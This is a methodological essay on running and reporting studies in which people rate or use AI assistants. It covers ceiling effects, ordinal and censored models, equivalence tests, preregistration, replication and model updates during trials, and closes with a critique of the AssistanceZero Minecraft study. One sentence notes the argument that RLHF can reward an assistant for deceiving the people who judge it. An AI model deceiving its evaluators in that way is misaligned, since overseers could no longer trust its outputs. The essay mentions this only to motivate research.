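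Researchers can also blame a ceiling too readily for a null result. A ceiling is a reason to doubt the result, but it is not evidence that an effect exists. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* (Šimkovic and Träuble, 2019) describes a dispute over a 2008 experiment by Schnall, in which people who had read words related to cleanliness judged moral transgressions less harshly. A replication found no such difference, which Schnall attributed to a ceiling because the replication's ratings were higher overall. Other researchers reanalysed the data, including with a method designed for ceilings, and still found no effect. One simulation suggested that the replication had a 70 to 84% chance of detecting the original effect despite the ceiling.

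### Avoiding a ceiling before the study

A pilot with 20 people is usually enough to reveal a serious ceiling effect. In the model above, 16% of people give the better assistant a 5, yet a true gain from 3 to 4 is still measured as 0.93. But if half the pilot participants give a 5, the scale needs revising.

When every assistant does well on a task, the best solution is often to make the task harder. If the task is to plan a weekend in a city with good trains, researchers can add a wheelchair user, a tight budget and a festival that has filled the hotels. The conclusion then applies to difficult trips, which may be the ones where people need an assistant.

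Extra scale points help little unless they extend the range. If researchers add a 6 and a 7 above the old 5, and people keep using the lower numbers as before, true means of 5 and 6 give observed means of 4.99 and 5.92. But if the top point is still labelled "excellent" and the new points only divide the same range more finely, satisfied participants will still choose the top one. In simulations reported in *Exploration of Likert scale in terms of continuous variable* (Huh and Gim, 2025), going from five to seven points over the same range raised the chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.5 with 50 people per group only from 66% to 68%.

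Anchors, the labels that give the points their meaning, can keep ratings from bunching at the top of a scale if the top labels are demanding. People give "very good" easily, but they are less likely to choose "I would book this plan without changing anything", and even less likely to choose "better than I could have planned with a day to spare". Researchers have to use the same labels for every condition, and should check in the pilot that people rank them in the intended order.

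Participants can also compare two plans directly. Suppose the true means for the two assistants are 5 and 6, and each person's opinions of them are independent. About 42% of people would then give both assistants a 5, so their ratings wouldn't show which one they prefer. If asked to choose, 76% of all participants would pick the better assistant. A direct comparison doesn't show whether either plan is good, so it works best alongside ratings.

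### Whether ratings are numbers

Averaging ratings assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. The steps may not be equal to participants, especially if they reserve a 5 for something exceptional. Suppose half of assistant A's ratings are 3 and half are 5, while 90% of assistant B's are 4 and 10% are 5. B has the higher average, 4.1 to 4.0. But if participants see the step from 4 to 5 as twice as large as the step from 3 to 4, a 5 should count as a 6, and A has the higher average, 4.5 to 4.2.

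Statisticians have argued for nearly a century about whether to treat ordered rating categories as evenly spaced numbers. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) warn that doing so can cause serious errors of inference. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, add that researchers cannot reliably detect these errors from such an analysis.

Choosing a non-parametric test, which doesn't assume normally distributed errors, may not avoid the assumption that ratings are evenly spaced. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, reviewed 94 papers from the 2024 CHI conference and found that 319 of 527 tests on ordered data assumed even spacing, and 154 of those 319 were non-parametric. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, makes this assumption because it subtracts one rating from another before ranking the differences.

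*Talking body*, an experiment on how people perceive social agents, cites a well-known defence of using parametric tests on Likert data, even with small samples and skewed answers, with "no fear of 'coming to the wrong conclusion'". Huh and Gim's simulations support a milder version of this claim. They simulated continuous opinions and compared them with the same opinions converted into ratings. Ratings with five or more points kept over 95% of the effect size, required less than 10% more participants and produced false positives at close to the normal rate. *A Comparison of Parametric and Non-Parametric Methods Applied to a Likert Scale* found that parametric and non-parametric tests led to practically the same conclusions on real survey data.

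This evidence is reassuring about everyday comparisons, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Huh and Gim divided the range of opinions into equal steps, so they assumed the even spacing that critics doubt. They also cut off the opinions at both ends before converting them, so their 95% figure doesn't account for what was already lost to a ceiling. The survey had large groups with similar distributions, and any reasonable method should do well under those conditions.

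Readers can often check whether the spacing matters if the paper reports how many people chose each answer. A ranks above B whatever the spacing if at least as many people give A a rating of 2 or higher as give B one, and the same holds for 3 or higher and so on up to the top, with more people favouring A at one or more of these levels. In the example above, B has more ratings of 4 or higher (100% against 50%), but A has more 5s (50% against 10%), so the order depends on the spacing.

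The full distribution of ratings can matter more than which group has the better average. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which marines and college students rate how often they feel sad. The marines are less sad on average, and 40% of them are never sad, compared with 5% of the students. But 30% of the marines are always sad, compared with 20% of the students. A developer whose assistant produced such a pattern would want to know about the unhappy 30% before treating the better average as a success.

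Averages of several items seem adequate for most comparisons, provided the answers are not bunched at one end. For single items, skewed answers and interaction effects, researchers should at least check the result with a method that doesn't assume equal steps between response options.

### Ordinal regression step by step

Syiem and Velloso recommend cumulative ordinal regression, which uses the order of the answers but not the distances between them. For a five-point item, it works as follows:

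1. Assume that each answer comes from a hidden, continuous opinion. For the reference assistant, B, these opinions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Divide the hidden scale with four cutpoints. People answer 1 if their opinion is below the first, 2 if it is between the first and second, and so on.
3. Find the cutpoints from the cumulative shares. If 10% of people gave B a 1, the first cutpoint is −1.28, because 10% of a standard normal distribution lies below that value. If another 15% gave a 2, the cumulative share is 25% and the second cutpoint is −0.67.
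4. Shift the whole distribution by an amount β for assistant A and leave the cutpoints where they are. The probability of an answer of k or lower is then Φ(τₖ − β), where τₖ is the cutpoint above answer k. Subtracting the probability for k − 1 gives the probability of answering exactly k.
5. Work backwards from the data. The software estimates the cutpoints and β together, choosing the values that make the observed answers most probable.

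The table continues the example with invented shares for the other answers and a β of 0.5.

| Answer | Share for B | Cumulative share | Cutpoint above | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | −1.28 | 4% |
| 2 | 15% | 25% | −0.67 | 8% |
| 3 | 30% | 55% | 0.13 | 23% |
| 4 | 30% | 85% | 1.04 | 35% |
| 5 | 15% | 100% | none | 30% |

In this version of the model, β can be interpreted much like Cohen's d. The model can also recover differences that a ceiling has shrunk. In the earlier example, 50% of people gave the AI planner a 5 and 84% gave the human expert a 5. On the hidden scale, the average opinion of the AI is exactly at the cutpoint for a 5 and that of the expert is one standard deviation above it, so the model recovers the full difference of 1.0. But if everyone gives the expert a 5, the model cannot estimate how far above the cutpoint the average opinion of the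 expert is.

The standard version of the model assumes that opinions are equally spread out in every condition and that changing the assistant shifts people by the same amount at every cutpoint. An assistant that some users love and others hate violates both assumptions. Researchers can test these assumptions and use extensions that relax them. If participants rate more than one condition, the model also needs terms for differences between people.

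Syiem and Velloso reanalysed a study by Fitton and colleagues of 102 people who learned a puzzle in virtual reality, either by doing it or by watching one of three avatars. The original paper reported no differences on any of nine workload ratings. Using ordinal regression, Syiem and Velloso found two differences. People who watched an avatar of themselves reported less physical demand (p = 0.019) and more stress (p = 0.037) than those who did the puzzle.

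That is weak evidence that the differences are real, though it may show that the method is more sensitive. Nine ratings with three comparisons each make 27 tests, which would produce one or two p-values below 0.05 on average if nothing differed. Neither result would remain significant after correcting for that many tests. A rank-based test, which doesn't assume even spacing between scale points, found no significant difference in physical demand.

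### Models for scores above the limit

A censored model, or Tobit model, deals with a ceiling more directly. It treats a score at the limit as "this much or more" and uses the distribution of the remaining scores to estimate how far the true scores extend above it. Wang and Li applied it to 96 young adults who had to recall 12 words twice. A third of them got all 12 right the first time and 42% did the second. An ordinary t-test gave an improvement of 0.18 words (p = 0.094), while the censored model gave 0.38 (p = 0.045).

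The larger estimate depends on the assumption that true scores follow a normal distribution above the limit, where nobody has observed them. The method worked very well in Wang and Li's simulations, but those used data that met this assumption. The model also treats scores below the limit as evenly spaced, so it suits the total of several items better than a single five-point rating. Researchers should report both the corrected and uncorrected results, because a conclusion that holds only after correction is less secure than one that holds either way.

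### Showing that two assistants are equivalent

The non-significant result with 12 raters per group did not rule out a large difference. Researchers have to rule one out before they can claim that an assistant is as good as a human expert.

An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. If the margin is 0.3 points, the researchers run two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the assistant is worse by 0.3 or more and one against the possibility that it is better by 0.3 or more. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the assistant and its comparison are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference is between −0.3 and 0.3.

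| 90% interval for the difference | Conclusion with a margin of 0.3 |
|---|---|
| −0.10 to 0.20 | Equivalent |
| −0.40 to 0.50 | Undecided, although many papers would call this "no difference" |
| 0.10 to 0.26 | Equivalent, with a real difference too small to matter |
| 0.40 to 0.80 | Different by more than the margin |

If a team doesn't fix the margin in advance, it can get an interval of −0.1 to 0.45 and then decide that half a point is too small to matter. The margin should come from a practical question, such as how much lower a rating customers would accept for a free assistant than for a paid adviser.

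Showing equivalence takes many participants. If the assistant and the expert are truly equal, each group needs about 17/m² people for 80% power, where m is the margin in standard deviations, so a margin of 0.3 requires about 190 people per group. Showing only that the assistant is no worse than the expert requires a single one-sided test and, at the same margin, about 140 people per group.

A ceiling can make even a properly conducted equivalence test misleading. If the AI planner averages 4.60 on a scale that ends at 5, the expert cannot beat it by more than 0.40, however good the expert is. With a margin of 0.5, only sampling error could make the planner fail. In the earlier example, 40 raters per group would give a 90% interval of about 0.15 to 0.48 for the expert's lead, so the planner would pass despite a true gap of 1.0. In simulations, Šimkovic and Träuble also found that groups that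 truly differed could pass an equivalence test when scores were near a ceiling or floor.

Schnuerch and colleagues offer another approach, a Bayes factor, which compares how well different hypotheses predicted the data. One hypothesis is that answers have the same distribution in both conditions, so the evidence can favour equality instead of merely failing to reject it. A Bayes factor doesn't remove the ceiling either, since two assistants can receive the same ratings because the scale doesn't go any higher.

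The best protection against an insensitive questionnaire is to include a condition that should score differently, such as an older assistant known to make more mistakes. If participants rate the older assistant's plans as highly as the expert's, the questionnaire does not distinguish good plans from worse ones, and equal ratings for the new assistant and the expert are very weak evidence that their plans are equally good.

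### Testing many items and reporting the good ones

If a questionnaire has ten items that correlate at 0.5 and the assistants are equally good, there is about a 29% chance that at least one item shows a significant difference. A paper that reports only that item will seem to have found a specific difference, such as the new assistant being "more attentive".

Selection also inflates the size of the effect. With 20 people per group and no true difference, the item most favourable to the new assistant will show an advantage of about d = 0.34 on average, whether or not it reaches significance. Schrum and colleagues recalculated the published p-values in papers that had tested related items separately without a correction. On average, 40% of each paper's results were no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. That correction is strict,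 particularly for correlated items, so some of the results that lost significance may have been real.

Averaging several rating items into one score is usually better than testing each item separately, provided the items measure the same thing and the researchers chose them before seeing the results. If the items measure different things, the researchers can name one as the primary outcome and correct the tests on the others for multiple comparisons. Preregistering this choice lets readers confirm that the researchers made it before seeing the results.

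The paper should still show the answers to every item, because an average can hide a failure. Suppose the new assistant scores half a point higher on friendliness, clarity and speed but a full point lower on "It did what I asked", the item that matters most for a claim about alignment. Its four-item average is still 0.125 points higher.

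## Registering and reporting the study

Naming one primary outcome guards against a lucky result only if the researchers don't switch to another one later. Preregistration lets readers check whether they did. The researchers post a time-stamped record of their hypotheses, design and analysis in a public registry, such as the Open Science Framework, before they collect any data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan in advance and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, which removes much of the incentive to leave a null result unpublished.

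### Writing a preregistration

"We will compare user satisfaction with the two assistants" would be a nearly worthless preregistration. With four questionnaire scores, two possible rules for excluding people and two statistical models, the researchers would still have 16 ways to run the comparison, and could report whichever came out best. For the trip-planning study, a useful version would fix at least the following:

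- the hypothesis: plans that adults make with assistant A meet more of their requirements than plans they make with B
- the primary outcome: how many items on the participant's private list the plan meets, according to raters who don't know which assistant produced it
- the sample: 64 people per assistant, with no test of the data before the last session
- the exclusions: only people who fail a language check before the researchers assign them to an assistant
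- the analysis: the difference between the two averages with a 95% interval, and one requirement as the smallest difference that would matter
- the assistants: the exact model version and instructions, and what the researchers will do if the provider changes the model

A seemingly harmless exclusion rule can bias the comparison. Excluding everyone who finishes in under five minutes, for example, would probably remove more users of B, which starts work immediately, than of A, which asks questions first.

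Researchers can still explore the data in other ways if they label those results as exploratory. They can also depart from the plan for a good reason. In *Changes in Research Ethics, Openness, and Transparency in Empirical Studies*, Salehzadeh Niksirat, Goswami and colleagues had planned to compare conference papers from two years with a z-test. That test is unreliable when percentages are close to 0 or 100, as several of theirs were, so they used another method and published an explanation of the change.

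### What journals and conferences require

Most fields now recommend similar things, but they differ in what they enforce.

| Field and standard | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine: registration policy of the leading journals, and CONSORT 2025 | Registering a trial by the time the first participant enrols; reporting where readers can find the protocol, analysis plan and any shared data | Sharing the data |
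| Psychology: reporting standards of the American Psychological Association (APA) | Reporting how the researchers set the sample size, whom they excluded, and effect sizes with intervals | Preregistration and public data, unless the journal demands them |
| Any field: Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines | Whatever a journal adopts from them, which can be disclosure, sharing or independent checks | Everything the journal doesn't adopt |
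| Human-computer interaction: CHI, mid-2025 | No sharing of data or materials | Supplementary materials, which CHI "strongly encouraged" |
| Machine learning: NeurIPS, mid-2025 | A checklist that covers participants' instructions, pay and ethics approval, on which authors may answer "no" | Submitting code and new datasets |

The two conferences' wording on sharing comes from *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (Collins, 2025), and the conferences may have changed it since.

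A medical researcher who skips registration may be unable to publish in a leading journal, but a researcher submitting to CHI faces no such penalty. Human-computer interaction also had no specialist journal that accepted registered reports when Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues wrote their paper, although more than 300 other journals did.

CONSORT and the APA standards govern what a paper reports, so a weak study can comply with them. For example, if everyone in a trial knew which condition each participant was in, the paper meets the item on blinding by reporting this. Reporting it is still useful because readers can then allow for the weakness.

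*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a voluntary standard for how AI developers report evaluations of whether models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. If a developer compares a model with people, the report should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. If there is no such comparison, the report should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with this standard. The reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few details were missing from all three.

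### What papers report in practice

Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues checked 118 papers from CHI 2017 and 127 from CHI 2022 against 45 criteria for ethics, openness and transparency. The 2022 papers did better on 18 of the criteria. The table shows some of the criteria that matter most for judging a study with human participants.

| Practice, among papers to which it applies | CHI 2017 | CHI 2022 |
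|---|---|---|
| Preregistered a study | 0% | 6% |
| Justified the sample size of a quantitative study | 1% | 6% |
| Shared the questionnaire | 23% | 32% |
| Shared raw quantitative data | 1% | 12% |
| Shared the code for the analysis | 1% | 10% |
| Reported effect sizes | 37% | 52% |
| Reported confidence intervals | 11% | 20% |

These figures are, if anything, too high, because a paper with several studies was counted as meeting a criterion if any one of them met it. Authors also seem to overestimate their openness. On average, 12% of CHI 2022 papers in the audit shared materials such as questionnaires and software, while about 40% of CHI authors in an earlier survey said they did something similar.

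Only seven of the 127 papers from 2022 had a preregistration, but most of the papers were exploratory, and just 27 tested hypotheses stated in advance. Even if all seven preregistered papers were among those 27, about three-quarters of the confirmatory papers had no preregistration.

Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues say the remaining criteria did not improve, but their samples were too small to establish that. They based their sample size on a difference between 27.6% and 31%. By the standard formula, detecting a rise that small takes about 2,800 papers from each year, and with their samples they could reliably detect only a rise of about 17 percentage points or more. The reporting of effect sizes could plausibly have changed by anything from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 32, so we can't tell from the audit whether it improved.

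Sample size calculations are often hard to check. *An evaluation of reproducibility and errors in published sample size calculations* (2024) examined 95 calculations made with G\*Power, a popular program, and found that 71 gave too little detail to tell whether they contained an error. A sample size justification should state the effect size, the significance threshold, the power and the exact test, so that readers can repeat the calculation.

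Other audits give a similar picture:

- Ma and colleagues, who designed the SPHERE template, reviewed 39 papers on systems built around language models. Five had more than 30 participants. Of the 25 that measured how a system performed in use, eight relied on Likert ratings alone. Only one of the 39 reported whether its questionnaire items were consistent with one another.
- Moussaoui, Marra-Dotts and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors (2020–2024)*, found that most articles in that journal mentioned neither how the researchers had chosen the sample size nor any open-science practice.
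- Ticona, Liaqat and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *What Do We Mean by "Pilot Study"*, used a language model to classify 904 CHI papers that mention a pilot study. About 22% gave detailed findings from the pilot and 6% gave none. The model was right only 53 to 73% of the time when the researchers checked where it thought papers described their pilots, so these shares are rough.
- *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Of these, 49 compared the models with people, but only one said how long the people had to answer. Without that, readers can't tell whether a model that "beats humans" beat people who were taking care or people who were rushing.

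None of these audits covers alignment research as a category, so they don't show how common the same weaknesses are in that field. The CHI figures are probably the closest guide for studies in which people use an assistant and rate it, but some of those studies appear at machine-learning conferences, where practices differ.

### What happens when researchers repeat a study

The push for these rules came largely from failed replications. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported that only 36% of the psychology findings it retested had replicated. Many psychology journals have since adopted preregistration and open data.

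*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* summarises two large projects from 2026 on the social and behavioural sciences. In the first, Tyner and colleagues tested published claims with new data. About half of the claims showed the original pattern, and the new effects were typically less than half the size of the originals. In the second, Aczel and colleagues had independent analysts reanalyse the original data using defensible methods of their own choice. Of these reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original paper, but only 34% came close to its numerical estimate.

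The change from 36% to about half does not show that research has improved, because the projects covered different fields and papers. Since effects shrank in the replications, a follow-up study planned around a published effect may be too small. If a paper reports that an assistant improved plans by d = 0.5 but the real effect is half that, a second study with 64 people per group would have only a 29% chance of detecting it. It would need about 250 per group to reach 80% power.

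The guidelines distinguish three ways to check a result: repeating the same analysis on the same data, trying a different analysis on the same data, and collecting new data. They report that passing one check is almost no indication that a result will pass the others. None of the three necessarily reveals a bias in the study's design. If researchers tell participants which assistant is new, their result may survive every reanalysis, and another team that tells participants the same thing may well get the same result.

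Sharing data seems to help. According to the guidelines, journals that require it publish more reproducible results. About a quarter of articles in fields with such requirements still contain significant coding errors, but sharing the data makes it possible to find them.

Researchers who study people and technology rarely attempt replications. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues cite a count of 891 studies in human-computer interaction, 3% of which were attempts to replicate an earlier result. Doane, Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)*, found a higher share of about 9%, but about three-quarters of those replications came from teams that included one of the original researchers.

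### A practitioner's distrust, and some replies

Collins, who works on using AI to improve financial decisions, says he has read hundreds of experimental papers on human-AI interaction and mostly distrusts them. He thinks the field has ignored psychology's replication crisis, with weak theory, small samples, flexible analyses and hardly any preregistration. By his estimate, fewer than 10% of the papers he has read have data in an open repository. He also emailed many researchers to ask for data and materials. About 20% sent them within a day, typically researchers in economics, management and business schools. Most of the others never replied.

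This is one reader's impression. Collins chose what to read for his own purposes, and he doesn't list the papers or count the emails. His estimate of data sharing is close to the figure for CHI 2022. He also sees no trend in the right direction, but in the audit, sharing of raw quantitative data and analysis code rose from 1% to at least 10% in five years, which is still very low.

He expects practitioners to drop whatever doesn't work, but he doesn't expect a wave of failed replications, because rebuilding someone else's custom software takes too much effort. Practitioners may indeed drop a button that nobody clicks, but those who follow user ratings would keep an assistant that people enjoy using while it misleads them.

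In *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026) interviewed 18 researchers who build systems around language models. The interviews were not about Collins's criticism, but they help explain what he saw and provide a partial defence of the field. Many preferred commercial models, which were easier to build prototypes with and often performed better, even though a company can withdraw such a model at any time. Several thought that exact reproduction mattered less in their field, whose purpose is often to invent new ways of interacting with computers. They thought it was enough if another team could recreate the technique with a different model. Some systems contain dozens of prompts, and interviewees argued that printing them all would make the few that matter hard to find.

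These replies are convincing when a paper claims that an interface is possible and that people use it in interesting ways. They don't support a claim that people do better with the interface, which needs the same evidence whether the software is new or old. The interviews also support some of Collins's suspicions. One researcher recalled that a small change to a prompt had disrupted a workshop, but hadn't reported this in the paper. Others were reluctant to describe how they had tested their prompts, because the process might look unsystematic.

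Researchers can reasonably cite cost as a reason for not maintaining an old prototype, but not for withholding a questionnaire or a table of anonymous ratings. Conversations with a chatbot are harder to share because personal details, such as those of a break-up, may identify the participant. In that case, researchers can publish the ratings and explain why they are keeping the transcripts private.

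### When the model changes during the study

Trials of AI's effect on people have problems that reporting standards for drugs or questionnaires never had to cover. The 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in summer 2025 discussed 16 such studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Researchers did not expect to publish three of them, for commercial or security reasons. Only 16 of the 53 people invited for interview took part, and just one of the 16 worked at an AI company, so the interviews are better evidence of which problems occur than of how often they occur.

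Practitioners said that blinding participants was often infeasible. They also worried that the system under test could change without notice. One practitioner preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that supposedly the same model had begun to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available.

How much a model update during a study distorts the results depends on when people take part. In the trip-planning study, suppose assistant A beats assistant B by 1 requirement with the original model. An update then makes both assistants better at guessing what people want, and A's lead shrinks to 0.2. If the researchers test both assistants throughout and half the sessions take place after the update, they will find a lead of about 0.6, which is a fair comparison of the assistants but describes neither version of the model. If they instead run all the A sessions before the update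 and all the B sessions after it, the comparison is biased because only B benefits from the better model.

Researchers can ask the provider for a fixed, dated version of the model for the length of the study. They should also record the version, date and settings for every session. Because a provider can change safety filters without changing the model's name, researchers can also send the same 30 requests every morning and look for a sudden change in the answers. If they find one, they can report the results from before and after the change separately.

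A comparison group without AI is just as hard to keep stable. A patient in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but anyone can open a chatbot. If 20% of the group without AI do so and get the full benefit of 4 requirements, the measured benefit falls to 3.2. Excluding these people could bias the result, because they may be the ones who found the task hardest. In the 2026 guidelines, the main analysis therefore compares the groups as assigned, whatever people did, and a second analysis estimates the effect of actually using AI. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit to using AI without losing their payment.

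Public documents can omit even basic facts about such trials. One interviewee said it is often very difficult to tell from an AI developer's report what a study involved, such as whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

### The 33 guidelines and the 0.005 threshold

The 33 guidelines of 2026 are the most detailed attempt so far to set standards for these trials. Many are familiar from medicine and psychology, such as preregistration and a single primary outcome. Others address problems specific to AI. Under these, researchers should give both groups the same interface apart from the AI, use the same questions to check both groups for harms such as over-reliance, and disclose any support from the company whose product they are testing, including free access to its models.

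A template for stating the result is useful. For the trip-planning study, it might read: "Among UK adults planning a weekend trip, assignment to assistant A instead of B led to plans that met 1.0 more of their requirements (95% interval 0.3 to 1.7) in a single session. Claims about other tasks, users and model versions need further evidence." If researchers can't fill in one of these details, they have probably claimed more than they tested.

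The guidelines also set a threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. They make exceptions for direct replications and very large preregistered studies.

Lowering the significance threshold from the usual 0.05 to 0.005 reduces the share of false discoveries most when few of the tested ideas work. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas for improving assistants, only 100 of them work, and each study has 80% power. At 0.05, they will get 80 correct positive results and 45 false ones, so 36% of their discoveries will be wrong. At 0.005 with the same power, they will get only four or five false ones, so about 5% of their discoveries will be wrong. If half of the ideas work, the stricter threshold helps less, because only about 6% of discoveries are wrong even at 0.05.

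Keeping the same power requires about 70% more people (see the next table). The guidelines recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when no better estimate is available.

| True effect (d) | People per group at 0.05 | People per group at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 | 300 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 110 |

About half of the studies in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants or fewer in total, less than even the smallest design in the table needs. With two groups of 55, which matches their median, a study has about a 55% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 at the usual threshold and about a 22% chance at the stricter one. (One example in the guidelines gives a study with 30 people per group less than 20% power for this effect. That is true at 0.005, but at 0.05 the power is about 33%.)

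Without more participants, the stricter threshold also worsens the exaggeration of effect sizes in small studies. With two groups of 55, the observed d must be at least 0.55 to be significant at 0.005, compared with 0.38 at 0.05.

The right threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a trial finds, with p = 0.02, that an assistant steers people towards worse decisions, it would be reckless to ignore the result because it missed 0.005, though no threshold protects against bias.

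The guidelines themselves recommend treating p-values as a continuous measure of evidence, which does not fit well with a fixed cut-off. A sensible compromise is to call a first result suggestive if its p-value is between 0.005 and 0.05, report the exact p-value with the effect and its interval, and wait for a replication before relying on the result. The trip-planning result above would fall in this range, with p at about 0.0055.

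The framework's developers warn that nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research, and that it needs expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses it to design studies or make policy. They also caution against adopting only part of it, since strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. Still, a team that can't afford 300 participants per group can report exactly what it did.

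### What a paper must disclose

For a claim about an AI system that rests on human participants, a reader needs:

- the preregistration and its date, with every departure from the plan, or a statement that there was none
- the reason for the sample size, and how many people the researchers assigned, excluded and analysed in each condition
- the full instructions, questions and scale labels, and when participants answered them
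- the order of conditions and tasks, and how much practice people had
- what participants, experimenters, raters and analysts each knew about the conditions
- the model's name, version, settings and instructions, the dates of the sessions, and any change along the way
- what the comparison group could use, and how many of its members used AI anyway
- the results for every outcome, with effect sizes, intervals and the spread of answers
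- what the pilot found and what the researchers changed because of it
- where to find the data, code and materials, or why they are not available
- who paid for the study and who supplied the AI

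## A published study judged step by step

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, describe their human study in enough detail for a reader to check each step. They trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, and had 16 people compare it with two other assistants and with building alone. The paper is mainly about the training method, and the human study takes up three paragraphs of the main text and a short appendix.

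### The assistance game and the paper's claims

An assistance game is a mathematical model of helping. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows the goal, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person does. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) explains that such games are hard to solve because the assistant has to plan around its uncertain beliefs about the goal, which usually takes too much computation. Earlier work mostly used games with about ten possible goals or fewer. In the Minecraft game, the goal is one of more than 10^400 possible houses. The person sees the goal house as a transparent blueprint, while the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions.

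Laidlaw and colleagues claim that their method can solve a game of this size and that the resulting assistant saves real people work. They also claim that it beats an assistant trained by imitation, the usual first step in training a chatbot. Finally, they argue that assistance games avoid a fault of RLHF, which can reward an assistant for deceiving the people who judge it.

They first tested the assistants with a simulated builder, which needed 245 actions alone, 241 with the imitation-trained assistant and 179 with the new one. They then ran the human study to check whether real people benefit too.

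### What the participants did

After reading a guide to the game, each participant built a house alone for practice. They then built the same house four more times: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the new assistant and with an experienced Minecraft player. The order varied between participants. According to the project page, each participant had a different house, which none of the assistants, including the human, had seen before.

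The study was single-blind. Participants knew nothing about the assistants, not even whether the three differed. After each build, they filled in a questionnaire, and the researchers counted the blocks each participant had placed or broken.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness (1 to 5) | 90% interval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 1.7 | ± 0.3 | ± 0.36 |
| New | 3.1 | ± 0.4 | ± 0.49 |
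| Human expert | 4.0 | ± 0.5 | ± 0.61 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the new assistant than alone (one-sided p < 0.05).

The paper gives only 90% intervals. If they are based on the t distribution, the margin for 16 people is 1.753 standard errors at 90% and 2.131 at 95%, so each margin grows by about 22% at the 95% level. The published margins are rounded, so the second decimal in the last column is approximate.

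### The measures and their timing

The study collects both a rating and an objective count from the same people in the same session. The blueprint also lets the researchers know exactly what the participant is trying to build, which researchers in most studies of assistants do not, while the assistant still has to find out.

The action count leaves out time. Someone who stands back while the assistant slowly builds a wall uses few actions, even if the house takes twice as long. Reporting the minutes per build would have shown whether this happened.

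Participants rated each assistant straight after one build, so they had little to remember. But each assistant had only 16 builds in total. Even if none had a serious failure, the true rate of serious failures could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

The questionnaire had ten items, including "The assistant understood my intentions". Laidlaw and colleagues publish the wording of all ten and plot the answers to each, so readers can check for selective reporting. They report numbers in the text only for overall helpfulness, so the main comparison relies on a single item.

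### Sixteen people

Sixteen is an ordinary sample for this kind of research. *AssistanceZero* gives no reason for the number, though it is convenient for balancing four conditions. Other studies of physical or robotic assistance are about as small:

- *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) had 12 participants, who shared control of a robot arm.
- *Assistron* (2026) had 17, who used a robot to rearrange objects.
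- *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026) had eight, all employees of one research institute.

Sixteen people were more than enough to compare the new assistant with the imitation-trained one. The new assistant led by 1.4 points, or about 1.7 standard deviations, and a within-subjects study of this size would almost never miss a difference that large. But 16 people are too few to measure well how far the new assistant falls short of the expert.

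Giving each participant a different house was a good decision because the results cover 16 houses as well as 16 people. The appendix charts participants' age, gender and gaming experience but omits how the researchers recruited them, so readers can't tell whether any were colleagues or friends.

### Building the same house five times

The practice round and the varied order deal with the most obvious threat, the practice effect. The researchers drew four random orders and turned them into 16, one per participant, apparently by rotating each. Steady improvement as participants practise therefore favours no condition.

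Participants can keep improving after one practice round. On the invented learning curve from the trip-planning example (100 actions, then 80, 72, 68 and 67), the number of actions would still fall by 16% over the four rounds that count. However, someone building alone has to place every block, so practice can remove only mistakes and detours. If a perfect build takes 200 actions and a participant needed 230 in the practice round, later solo builds can take at most 13% fewer actions. Building times could have fallen much further, so counting actions was safer than measuring time.

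Repeating the house is reasonable because houses differ in size, and comparing a small house built with the assistant to a large one built without it would be useless. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) likewise had 12 people each do one task, such as making tea, three times with different kinds of guidance. But participants know the house better with every round. The house-building study therefore measures how much an assistant helps an unusual kind of user, one who has already built the same house between one and four times.

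Carry-over is harder to judge because the paper doesn't report which orders the researchers drew. Simple rotation doesn't balance which assistant follows which, so those orders determine how often people met the new assistant right after the imitation-trained one.

People may also carry habits from one assistant to the next. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe how a person in an assistance game chooses some actions partly to show the assistant the goal. Several participants seem to have discovered such a signal, since they praised the new assistant for removing several wrong blocks after they themselves had broken one or two. Someone who has learned this will probably try it on the next assistant. The appendix discusses learning but not carry-over. The eight-person assembly study, which has a weaker design in other respects, acknowledges that skill can carry over from one condition to the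 next.

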